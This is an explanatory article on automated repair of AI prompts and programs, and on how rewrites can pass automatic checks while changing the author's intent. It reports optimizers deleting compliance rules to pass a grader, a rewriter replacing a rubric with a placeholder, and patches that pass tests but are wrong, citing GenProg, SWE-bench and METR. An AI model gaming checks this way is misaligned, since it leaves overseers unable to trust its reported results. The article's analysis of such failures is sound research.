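# Automated repair of AI instructions that passes checks while changing intent

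## What is being repaired, and what it means to keep the author's intent

In automated repair of AI instructions, software, now usually a language model, rewrites an AI system's instructions until they pass an automatic check. *Instruction text* is any written artifact that directs an AI or automated system, and its *author* is the person or body whose wishes it should express. A rewrite can pass the check and still direct the system to do something the author would have refused. Often nobody notices, because people stop looking once the text passes.

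Instruction text comes in several kinds:

- A prompt is the standing text a language model receives along with each request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, discuss one for a travel adviser that includes an instruction to avoid handling bookings.
- A written rule is a line in a code of conduct for a model, for instance "Do not reveal a customer's address to another customer."
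- An access policy is a rule that a computer enforces to the letter: members of the payroll group may read the salary table, and nobody else may.
- A reward function is a formula that scores an agent while it learns, such as one point per metre walked and minus ten for a fall.
- A formal specification is a logical condition on a program. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives one for finding the common elements of two lists: everything in the result occurs in both inputs, and nothing occurs twice. (An empty list always satisfies it. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong".)

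Agents that carry out long tasks also keep skill files, which are notes on how to do a job. Tools now rewrite these files after failures, much as they rewrite prompts.

### The repair loop

The loop works the same way for every kind of text. When the text fails a check, a *rewriter*, which may be a language model or an older kind of program, proposes a change. A *checker* then accepts or rejects the change. The checker may be a test suite, a security scanner, a theorem prover, a numeric score or a second language model that grades outputs. The rewriter tries again after each rejection. Once the checker accepts a change, the new version replaces the old one and applies to every later case, including cases unlike any the checker tried.

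Commercial platforms present automated prompt repair as routine maintenance. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) illustrates the process with an apartment-leasing assistant. Someone reads about 50 failing conversations, labels each fault ("bot suggested a tour time that wasn't available") and groups the labels. The developer then builds automatic graders, one for formatting and one for whether the offered times were available. A *prompt optimizer*, a program that rewrites prompts to do better on such measures, uses the outputs, labels and graders to write a new prompt. The developer repeats the process until failure rates are acceptably low.

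Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a more guarded loop, which ran for months on contract and compliance review. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a patch to the prompt, and a third grades the text of the patch. None of them can apply anything. A coordinating agent holds that power, and it applies a patch only if the grader approves and a set of mechanical checks also passes. It then reruns the cases and keeps the patched prompt $a'$ in place of the old prompt $a$ only if

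$$R(a') \ge R(a),$$

where $R$ is the share of training cases that pass. The mechanical checks can overrule the grading model, never the reverse. This is a careful design by the standards of the field, but $R$ is a total. A patch that fixes three cases and breaks three others leaves $R$ where it was, and the rule keeps the patch. The loop sends newly broken cases back for another repair when the pass rate drops, so an even trade slips through.

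*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt defect as a shortcoming that makes the output deviate from what the user intended. It sorts these defects into six groups, the first of which includes ambiguous requests like "Make it better". This definition depends on the user's intent, but the checker's verdict does not. A failed check can mean that the prompt is wrong, that the model ignored a good prompt, or that the checker itself is wrong. In all of these cases, the rewriter can only edit the prompt.

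### Definitions

Let $X$ be the set of all situations the system might encounter. Let $b(a,x)$ be the behaviour that text $a$ produces in situation $x$, and $I(x)$ the set of behaviours the author would accept there. The author's *intent* is the whole function $I$. Its values are sets because authors will usually accept more than one behaviour, and it covers situations not mentioned in the text.

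Nobody has a complete record of the author's intent, $I$. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Even a short request can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4].

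A good deal of a model's acceptable behaviour occurs in situations the prompt doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left different subsets out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The travel adviser, for example, might warn about visas without being told to. But success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on a stated one. A rewrite can therefore lose a behaviour that the author relied on but never wrote down.

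The checker works with less. It runs a finite set of cases $T \subset X$, and in each it passes some set of behaviours $C(x)$. A rewrite $a'$ is *plausible*, a term that researchers on program repair coined for patches that pass their tests, if

$$b(a',x) \in C(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in T,$$

and *correct* if

$$b(a',x) \in I(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Where the checker is a score with a threshold, "plausible" means "scores high enough". A plausible rewrite can be incorrect for two reasons. $T$ is smaller than $X$, so the rewrite may fail on cases that were never checked. $C$ may also differ from $I$, so the rewrite can be wrong even on cases it passed. Either way, the rewrite is *overfitting*, meaning that it satisfies the checked cases without satisfying the requirement behind them.

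$C$ includes every unintended behavior of the surrounding software. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a rewriter replaced a grading prompt's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies then lacked the expected fields, and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt with the placeholder rubric.

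Correctness is too much to ask of one repair, since the old text may have had other faults. The more useful notion concerns damage. The set of *new violations* contains the situations in which the old text behaved acceptably and the new one does not:

$$V(a,a') = \{\,x \in X : b(a,x) \in I(x) \ \text{and}\ b(a',x) \notin I(x)\,\}.$$

A rewrite is *intent-preserving* if $V(a,a')$ is empty.

*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) describes a similar relation between programs. It calls the inputs on which a program meets its specification the program's competence domain, and it calls one program more correct than another if its competence domain contains the other's. If $I$ replaces the specification, "more correct" becomes "intent-preserving", and both terms include the case where the two domains are equal. The paper also shows why a test suite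 is a poor guide to whether a patched program is more correct than the original. The patched program can pass every test in $T$ but fail on inputs outside $T$ that the original handled, or it can fail a test in $T$ because of another existing fault and still be a strict improvement.

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt and request, so $b(a,x)$ is a probability distribution. "Acceptable" then has to mean that replies fall outside $I(x)$ less often than some rate the author tolerates. That rate has to be chosen for the application and can't be derived mathematically.

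Part of $V$ is measurable. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, complain that prompt optimizers often fix old failures while breaking earlier successes, and they put a number on it. If $S$ is the set of cases the previous prompt got right, and $F$ is the part of $S$ that the new prompt gets wrong, then

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{|F|}{|S|}.$$

Their optimizer stops if drift exceeds 10%. If a repair breaks as many cases as it fixes, drift shows the change but the pass rate $R$ does not. However, drift covers only cases with an answer key, and it assumes the key is correct.

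### Why the old behaviour is the wrong target

Requiring the new text to behave exactly like the old cannot replace $I$, because if $b(a',x) = b(a,x)$ for every $x$, the original failure remains.

Even if a repair must match the old text's behaviour only where that behaviour was acceptable, the requirement is still too strict wherever $I(x)$ has more than one member. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) applies this requirement to program patches. It divides the inputs into a buggy region and a correct region, and counts any change of behaviour in the correct region as breakage. This is fair for a function that adds two integers, since there is one right answer. Diallo and colleagues give a toy specification with several right answers, in which input $a$ may lead to $a$, $b$ or $c$, and input $c$ to $c$, $d$ or $e$. One program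 sends $a$ to $b$ and does nothing useful with $c$. Another sends $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $d$. The second is strictly more correct, although it copies none of the first one's good behaviour. Prompts nearly always allow several acceptable outputs too, since a reworded apology is a different output but almost never a violation.

Some tools instead stay close to the old *wording*. *POaaS* (2026), a prompt optimizer for small models that run on a user's device, accepts an edit only if a measure of lexical distance from the original stays under a fixed bound, with the stated aim of avoiding "intent drift". This check takes little compute and stops a rewriter from inventing a new task, but it does not limit how much an edit changes behaviour. For example, inserting "not" into an access rule can reverse its meaning while barely changing the lexical distance. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score,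 Losing Sight of the Task*, separates limits on the text from limits on the behaviour and points out that one line can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do very little.

Another option is to have a model read both versions. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) does this for agents' skill files. It lists the harms an update can do, including deleting valid rules, weakening guidance and adding patches that fit only one instance. A language model then scores each update, and a low score blocks it. The scoring criteria include whether useful old rules survive without unjustified deletion or weakening. This check at least targets the right thing, $V$, rather than sameness, but the reviewer compares only the texts and has to guess how an agent would behave under each.

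### A refund prompt, and four ways a rewrite can turn out

Suppose a shop's support assistant runs on the prompt "Refund orders under 50 dollars. Escalate all other refund requests to a member of staff." The shop wants fewer tickets to reach its staff, so its checker marks a ticket as failed whenever the assistant escalates. On three of the 20 test tickets, the assistant wrongly escalates an order under 50 dollars because shipping takes the total above 50. Every failed ticket is an escalation, so the rewriter proposes "Resolve every refund request directly," and all 20 tickets pass with the new prompt.

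| Test tickets | Old prompt | New prompt | Checker, old → new | Author, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small orders | refund | refund | pass → pass | acceptable → acceptable |
| 3 small orders with shipping on top | escalate | refund | fail → pass | unacceptable → acceptable |
| 5 orders of 50 dollars or more | escalate | refund | fail → pass | acceptable → unacceptable |

The rewrite raised the number of tickets that pass the checker from 12 to 20, but lowered the number with outcomes acceptable to the author from 17 to 15. The five large orders belong to $V$, as will every large order the shop receives. Chen and colleagues' drift is 5/17, or 29%, when measured against the author's answers, and 0/12 when measured against the checker's. Adding another thousand tickets would not help, because the fault is in the checker, $C$. A corrected checker that expected large orders to go to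 staff would catch the rewrite, provided the tickets included at least one large order.

Something very similar happened in one of Wahi's production loops. A data-import bug had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The assistant correctly flagged the omission, the checker scored that as a false alarm, and the optimizer removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt.

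The shop's rewrite could have gone otherwise, and the differences matter for any attempt to count failures.

An *incomplete fix* leaves some of the original fault in place. Suppose the new line reads "Ignore standard shipping when you compare an order with the 50-dollar limit", and one of the three mishandled tickets involved express shipping. The new line corrects the other two tickets but not that one, and large orders still go to staff. $V$ is empty, so the rewrite preserves intent even though it is not correct.

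A *changed intent* is any rewrite with a non-empty $V$, like the one that refunds everything. Yu and colleagues call this problem regression introduction, and they call leaving mistakes unrepaired incomplete fixing. They note that one patch can have both problems. The refund rewrite has only regression introduction, because it repairs all three real mistakes.

A *harmless rewording* changes the text, and perhaps the behaviour, but stays within $I$. For example, rewording an instruction as "If the order comes to less than 50 dollars, issue the refund; otherwise pass the ticket to a colleague" may change the tone of the replies. A test that required identical outputs would wrongly flag this change.

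The last possibility is a *change of mind that the author approves*. The shop's owner looks at the cost of staff time and decides to refund everything. Now $I$ itself has changed, and the rewrite that was a violation on Monday is correct on Tuesday, word for word the same. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies the nearby case of people who replace or delete goals while an agent is partway through a task, and finds that agents do worse on such tasks than on matched ones where the goal holds still. In tasks that involve calling software functions, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong slot, so even a legitimate change of intent can go in badly. (That work calls the user's change "intent drift". *POaaS* uses the same phrase for a change the user never asked for, which makes the literature easy to misread.)

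A change in the assistant's behaviour is a violation unless the owner approved that specific change. An owner who signs off on "fewer needless escalations" has not agreed to an automatic refund on a 4,000-dollar order. Without the owner's decision, a reviewer could not distinguish an approved change from a violation, even with both prompts and a full record of the assistant's behaviour.

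## What program repair learned about patches that pass tests but are wrong

Researchers have studied the repair loop on ordinary computer programs for more than a decade, using a test suite as the checker. Programs are easier to study than prompts because a program normally behaves the same way on the same input, and because a human developer has usually already written a fix for each bug in the standard benchmarks. Researchers can therefore check whether a patch that passed its tests was correct, and they have often found that it was not.

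### How generate-and-validate repair works

Most of the tools discussed here belong to a family called generate-and-validate. The user supplies a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. The passing tests represent behaviour to keep, and the failing ones represent the bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how GenProg, a well-known early tool, goes on from there:

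1. It runs the tests and records which statements execute. Statements that run only in failing tests are suspects, and so are statements that run in both failing and passing tests.
2. It makes a population of random patches. Each one deletes suspect code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that programmers repeat themselves and have probably got the same logic right somewhere else.
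3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects patches at random with a bias towards high scores, recombines and mutates them, and returns to step 3. It stops when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

Other tools search for patches differently. RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its older name, TrpAutoRepair) tries single random edits instead of using a genetic algorithm. SPR and Prophet use templates, such as adding a condition to an existing "if" statement. All of them still accept a patch if the patched program passes the tests.

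### The audit of GenProg

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Similar success was reported for two other repair tools, RSRepair and AE, on the same benchmark. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) then compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 produced a wrong output on at least one of the tests GenProg had used to accept them.

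All 304 of the bad acceptances came from faulty checks on two programs, libtiff and PHP. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to signal whether it finished without an error, so a patched tool could write a garbled image and still pass. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched PHP interpreter, so a patch could affect its own test result. The harness also ignored part of the exit code, so an interpreter that crashed in the middle of the test script could count as a success.

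Qi and colleagues call such a test a weak proxy because it checks a property that may not accompany correct output. They set those patches aside and examined the 110 that did pass. Five of these were correct, and together they fixed two defects.

| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
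| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

(Thirty-six of the 105 "defects" turned out to be deliberate changes of functionality, with no bug to fix. That makes 55 repairs look odder still.)

The last column explains most of the others. Nearly every plausible patch, however complicated it looked, had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or inserting a single early exit. Typically, one test exercises a buggy feature and no other test uses that feature, so a patch can eliminate the failure by removing the feature. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow. The suite tested a case where the check wrongly triggered, but none where it needed to trigger. The patches deleted the check, which reopened an earlier version's security hole, through which a remote attacker could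 run code. Patches for another defect left the compression program gzip unable to do standard decompression.

To see how much the elaborate search had contributed, the same team built Kali, a tool that can *only* remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces an "if" to go always one way, or inserts a return statement. On the same 105 defects, with the test scripts corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. That equals or beats all three of the other tools. (In the three correct cases, deleting something was the right repair.)

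Qi and colleagues checked whether stronger tests would lead GenProg to correct patches, and found that they only ruled out wrong ones. They corrected the scripts, added a test exposing each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of which passed the tests but were incorrect. After they added two more tests to expose those, GenProg produced no patches, which is better for a user than a patch that deletes a security check. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained no correct patches for these defects. SPR's search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's.

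Human readers may also have missed the problem. An earlier study had found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort, possibly because short deletions are easy to read. Qi and colleagues observe that the study does not indicate whether any participant noticed the patches were wrong.

### Measuring overfitting with tests the tool never saw

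The GenProg audit relied on experts judging patches by hand. To avoid relying on such judgement, Smith and colleagues gave each program two independent test suites, one for the repair tool to use and one held back for evaluating its patches. They used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, which students had written as homework in an introductory course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. The test generator KLEE produced the other, with some manual additions, to exercise every branch of a model solution.

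GenProg found at least one patch for about 60% of the versions it tried to repair with the instructor's suite. The median patch passed every test the tool had seen and 75% of the held-out ones. RSRepair's figures were similar. Results were worse when a program already passed most of its tests. Both tools were then more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them, because most of the behavior a patch could change was already correct. Production prompts that go through repair loops usually pass most of their tests already, too.

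One assignment asked for the median of three integers. A student's program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using the six generated tests, GenProg moved a condition so that the program returns the third number in nearly every case where the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the patch passes all six. On the instructor's suite, the patch fixes (8, 2, 6) but breaks (6, 2, 8), where the program now returns 8, and (8, 6, 2), where it returns 2. The student's buggy program had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the repaired one passes five. The two broken inputs are new violations and belong to the set $V$ defined earlier.

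Smith and colleagues also tested some popular remedies:

- Higher coverage in the suite used for repair did improve patches.
- Where the tests came from mattered a good deal. Patches built against the instructor's requirements-based tests generalised far better than patches built against the automatically generated ones.
- Trimming a patch to its smallest working form made no detectable difference.
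- Running the tool 20 times and letting the resulting patches vote on each output barely helped, because the patches tended to make the same mistakes.

The students' own final fixes also overfitted, often failing held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. These were tiny programs written by beginners, so the 75% figure does not transfer to professional software. Still, the comparison suggests that working towards a visible score causes overfitting in both people and tools.

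### How rare correct patches are

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, used SPR and Prophet to examine 16 versions of the search space for each of the 69 genuine defects in GenProg's benchmark. For 45 of the defects, no version contained a correct patch. For 15 of the remaining 24, no version contained more than one, and the largest number for any defect was four. In the parts of the space that the tools could explore in 12 hours, plausible patches (those that pass the tests) typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and by as much as a thousand to one. For PHP, the ratio was only tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute this to its test suite, which has ten times as many tests as that of any other program in the set.

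A richer search space, with more kinds of edit or more places to apply them, contained correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches in it. Testing the extra candidates used up time, and the search often reached one of the extra wrong-but-passing patches first.

A short calculation shows why passing a decent test can mean so little. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $s$ the share of correct candidates that the checker passes, and $\alpha$ its false-accept rate, the share of *incorrect* candidates that it passes. A random candidate is correct and passes with probability $sp$, and is incorrect and passes with probability $\alpha(1-p)$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

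$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{sp}{sp + \alpha(1-p)}.$$

Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and rejects 95% of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would accept 100 correct ones and 495 incorrect ones, so only about 17% of the accepted candidates would be correct. To raise that to 90%, the checker could accept only about 0.11% of incorrect candidates, or one in 900. GenProg did worse than this example, with 5 correct patches among 110 plausible ones, or about 4.5%.

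Repair tools also keep trying. If each attempt is independent and $p$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed, the chance that at least one wrong candidate passes in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - \alpha(1-p)\bigr)^n.$$

The table uses the same 1% and 5%. Its last three columns show the results for a loop that stops at the first candidate that passes.

| Candidates allowed | At least one wrong candidate would pass | Stopped on a correct one | Stopped on a wrong one | Found nothing |
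|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 40% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 92% | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 17% | 83% | under 1% |

With extra attempts, about five accepted repairs are still wrong for every one that is right. The extra attempts produce accepted repairs where the loop would otherwise have found none, and those repairs are usually wrong. Stopping early leaves the original fault in place, which may well be better.

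The calculation also shows how a tool can do better, which is to try the more promising candidates first. The value of $p$ among those candidates can be much higher than the average over the whole search space. Prophet, for example, ranks its candidates by their resemblance to past human patches. Its standard search space contained correct patches for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. Long and Rinard concluded that repair tools need information from outside the test suite. A language model trained on a great deal of human code has plenty of such information.

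### Language models and SWE-bench

Language models have made repair tools much better at proposing fixes. The usual measure is SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 Python projects. A tool receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the project developers' own fix for the issue. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for quality.

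Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 patches from three leading tools that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' change touched. When they ran every test in each project, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own. For 260 patches (29.6%), the model found an input on which the two behaved differently.

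A patch can differ without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They could not decide the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong if every undecided patch is counted as acceptable, and about 31% if they are all counted as wrong.

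One of the wrong patches resembled GenProg's. In the algebra package SymPy, creating a point in a certain mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch skipped the check in that mode, which stopped the false error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. Crude deletion no longer dominates, though. Of the 77 inspected patches, 21 differed from the developers' because the tool had added something extra, and only 4 because it had left something out.

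We can roughly estimate the quantities in the formula from these figures. The three tools made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed the tests and perhaps 97 of those were wrong. If every patch that failed the tests was also wrong, then 52% of all attempts were correct and the tests passed about 13% of the incorrect ones. About 89% of accepted patches were therefore right, even though the checker's false-accept rate was well above the 5% in the example. If only 1% of a tool's candidates were correct, the same checker would accept a set of patches of which only 7% were right. Much of the improvement since GenProg comes from better proposals, and a high success rate on one set of tasks doesn't show that the checker will be reliable on harder ones.

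In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had models write both the patch and the test used to check it, as tools must when an issue arrives without tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of 449 first attempts passed the model's own test, but 50 of those 229 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the model's own test (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. Where a patch had failed, the researchers then let the model revise the code or the test up to 15 times. This gave Claude 22 more passes, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. Claude's passes were therefore right 78% of the time on the first attempt but only 36% of the time after revision. The table above assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but here it evidently fell, since the remaining tasks were the ones the model had already got wrong.

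Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model and told it only whether the patch had passed. More than half of Claude's revised patches still failed the hidden tests. Even when the researchers let the models work directly from the hidden tests for the issue, 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke something else in the project.

Newer and stricter audits keep finding wrong or doubtful patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the benchmark, first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old suite never ran. It then creates deliberately wrong patches that the old tests accept, and writes tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports that the strengthened suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. It also reports that, before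 the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on quirks of the developers' own patch.

The most recent study, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the 500 Verified tasks, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. A language model acting as a hostile auditor then looked for tests that the developers' patch would pass and Claude's would fail. After this audit, only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. The drop is 26.8 percentage points over all 500 tasks, or about 32% of the patches that had passed. The paper mistakenly describes the 26.8 as a percentage of the passing patches.

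That 32% is comparable to Wang and colleagues' 29.6%, which also counted differences from the developers' patch, but not to their 11%, which counted errors. Ma and colleagues treat every such difference as evidence of a wrong patch, whereas Wang and colleagues could confirm only 22 of the 77 they inspected. The two figures don't establish a trend, because Wang and colleagues generated their tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model, and a stronger one would probably have found more differences in the same patches. Still, a model that passes far more of the tests produces many patches that behave differently from the developers' patch.

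### When the maintainers decide

Tests and reference patches are both substitutes for the judgment of the people who own the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sought that judgment directly by having four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a model or a person had written a given patch.

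The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. According to METR, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

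The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was too wordy or broke the project's conventions). Only the first two concern behaviour. For some models, poor quality accounted for much of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. The gap therefore includes patches rejected for style, and should not be read as the rate of wrong patches.

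METR lists several caveats. It does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, since better prompting might resolve many of the complaints. The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their work. The reviewers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. The study also used only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better.

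Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-made patches. Each patch was judged by five developers, and all five agreed on only 118 patches. Even the people best placed to know the author's intent, $I$, can't always tell where its boundary lies, so some of what an audit counts as error will be disagreement between reasonable reviewers.

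Checkers can also reject correct patches. OpenAI notes in a review of coding evaluations that the tests in a developer's change can be too strict, because they were written to validate that one change and not every acceptable solution. METR looked for this in a small sample and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of 27 issues. Such errors lower $s$ in the formula. A checker that reduces $\alpha$ by accepting only one particular solution may therefore help less than it seems to, and it pushes the repair tool towards imitating a reference solution that the tool cannot see.

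### What carries over to instruction text

Prompt repair favors deletion for almost the same reason program repair does. If a rule in a prompt causes a failure and no test case depends on the rule, removing it is the easiest way to pass. This is how Wahi's contract-review loop lost its tax-compliance rules. The libtiff overflow check suggests preventing this by giving every important rule a test case where it must apply and another where it must not. A test set built only from complaints will contain mostly the second kind, because people report refusals that annoyed them but seldom report ones that worked.

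Instruction repair also suffers from weak proxies. Wahi's placeholder rubric passed one, much as garbled images could pass the libtiff scripts. A loop that rewrites a grading prompt and then relies on that same grader has the same flaw as the PHP setup, in which a patch could alter its own test result. Smith and colleagues' finding on trimmed patches also offers little support for prompt optimizers such as *POaaS* that keep edits small to guard against changed intent.

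The base-rate formula applies to any rewriter and any checker, but nobody has good estimates of its inputs for instruction text. A language model repairing a prompt surely starts with a higher $p$ than GenProg's random edits had. How much higher depends on the task, and the 52% implied by the SWE-bench figures is for Python bugs.

Other lessons depend on properties that prompts lack, such as fixed semantics. A programming language defines what a program means, so one failing input proves a patch wrong, and a deterministic test that passes today will pass tomorrow. A prompt means whatever a particular model does with it, which varies from run to run and may change after a model upgrade. If a rewritten prompt leads to an unacceptable reply 5% of the time in some situation, a test that runs the situation once will miss the problem 95% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of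 seeing it at least once. Access policies and formal specifications are closer to programs because software interprets them exactly. A reward function falls in between, because it gives an exact score for any given behaviour but doesn't determine exactly what an agent will learn from it.

Prompt repair also lacks the locality of program repair. GenProg could narrow its search to statements that ran during a failing test, and a tester can confirm that a test suite has run every changed line. A model processes the whole prompt on every request, so any sentence may influence any reply. Repair tools therefore can't rule out sentences because they did not run, and testers can't report a coverage figure.

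The reference fix is the hardest thing to replace. *SWE-ABS*, Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all relied on a developer's patch to reveal where a tool's patch went wrong. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is inherent in working without a full specification, so improving test suites cannot eliminate it. That seems right about guarantees, but the share of correct patches can rise a lot without one, from GenProg's 5 in 110 to an estimated 89% for the SWE-bench tools. Information about intent helps raise it. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification of the wanted behaviour, the share of tasks whose hidden tests it passed rose from 85% to about 95%, though part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change. Having the model write its own specification first made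 no real difference.

Prompts rarely come with a specification or a repair known to be correct. Wang and colleagues had the issue, the full test suite and the developers' solution, and still could not decide 51 of 77 cases. Someone auditing a rewritten prompt usually has only the faulty old prompt and a list of complaints about it.

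## Prompts rewritten to raise a score

A prompt optimizer takes a starting prompt, a way to score outputs and a budget. It tries rewrites until the budget runs out, then returns the one that scored best. Most scores can go higher, so an optimizer often keeps changing a prompt that already works, whereas a program repair tool stops once the tests pass.

### How three optimizers pick a winner

The procedure in *TextGrad* (2024) imitates the way programmers train neural networks. A training program measures the error in a network's output, works backwards and computes a gradient for each part of the network, meaning the direction in which to adjust that part to shrink the error. TextGrad works backwards too, but its gradients are written criticism:

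1. It treats the system as a chain in which the prompt produces a reply and the reply receives an assessment.
2. A language model reads the assessment and writes a criticism of the reply.
3. The model then reads the prompt, the reply and that criticism, and writes a criticism of the prompt.
4. A model rewrites the prompt to answer the criticism, and the cycle starts again.

For a piece of text $u$ that feeds into another piece $v$, the feedback on $u$ is

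$$\nabla_f\!\left(u,\; v,\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\right),$$

where $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v$ is the criticism of $v$ that the model has already written and $\nabla_f$ is a further call to the model. The calculus is only an analogy. A small enough step in the direction given by a numerical gradient will reduce the error, but a rewrite that follows perfectly sensible criticism can make a prompt worse, so somebody still has to test each version.

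*GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the rewriter more information. It runs the prompt on sample tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A language model diagnoses problems from these records and proposes new wording, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps a Pareto frontier of prompts instead of only the single best one. A prompt stays on the frontier unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A prompt with a poor average can therefore survive because it solves two hard tasks, and later rewrites can reuse what it does right.

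PrefPO needs no numerical score at all. As Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, describe it, the user supplies a prompt and a plain-language description of a good output. The optimizer then works as follows:

1. If it has only one prompt, a model writes a variant, so that there are two to compare.
2. It picks two prompts at random from its pool and runs both.
3. A model reads the two outputs, chooses the better one and explains what the other lacked. It does not see the prompts, so it has to judge what they produced.
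4. A model rewrites the *losing* prompt with the help of that explanation, and the new version joins the pool. (This sounds backwards, but a repaired loser can overtake the old winner.)
5. After about 15 rounds, the prompt with the best results wins. If there is an answer key, "best" means the highest score on questions set aside for the purpose.

None of these procedures compares the new prompt's meaning with the old one's. PrefPO instructs its rewriter to keep the core task "exactly the same", but doesn't check whether the rewriter does so.

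### Gains on questions with right answers

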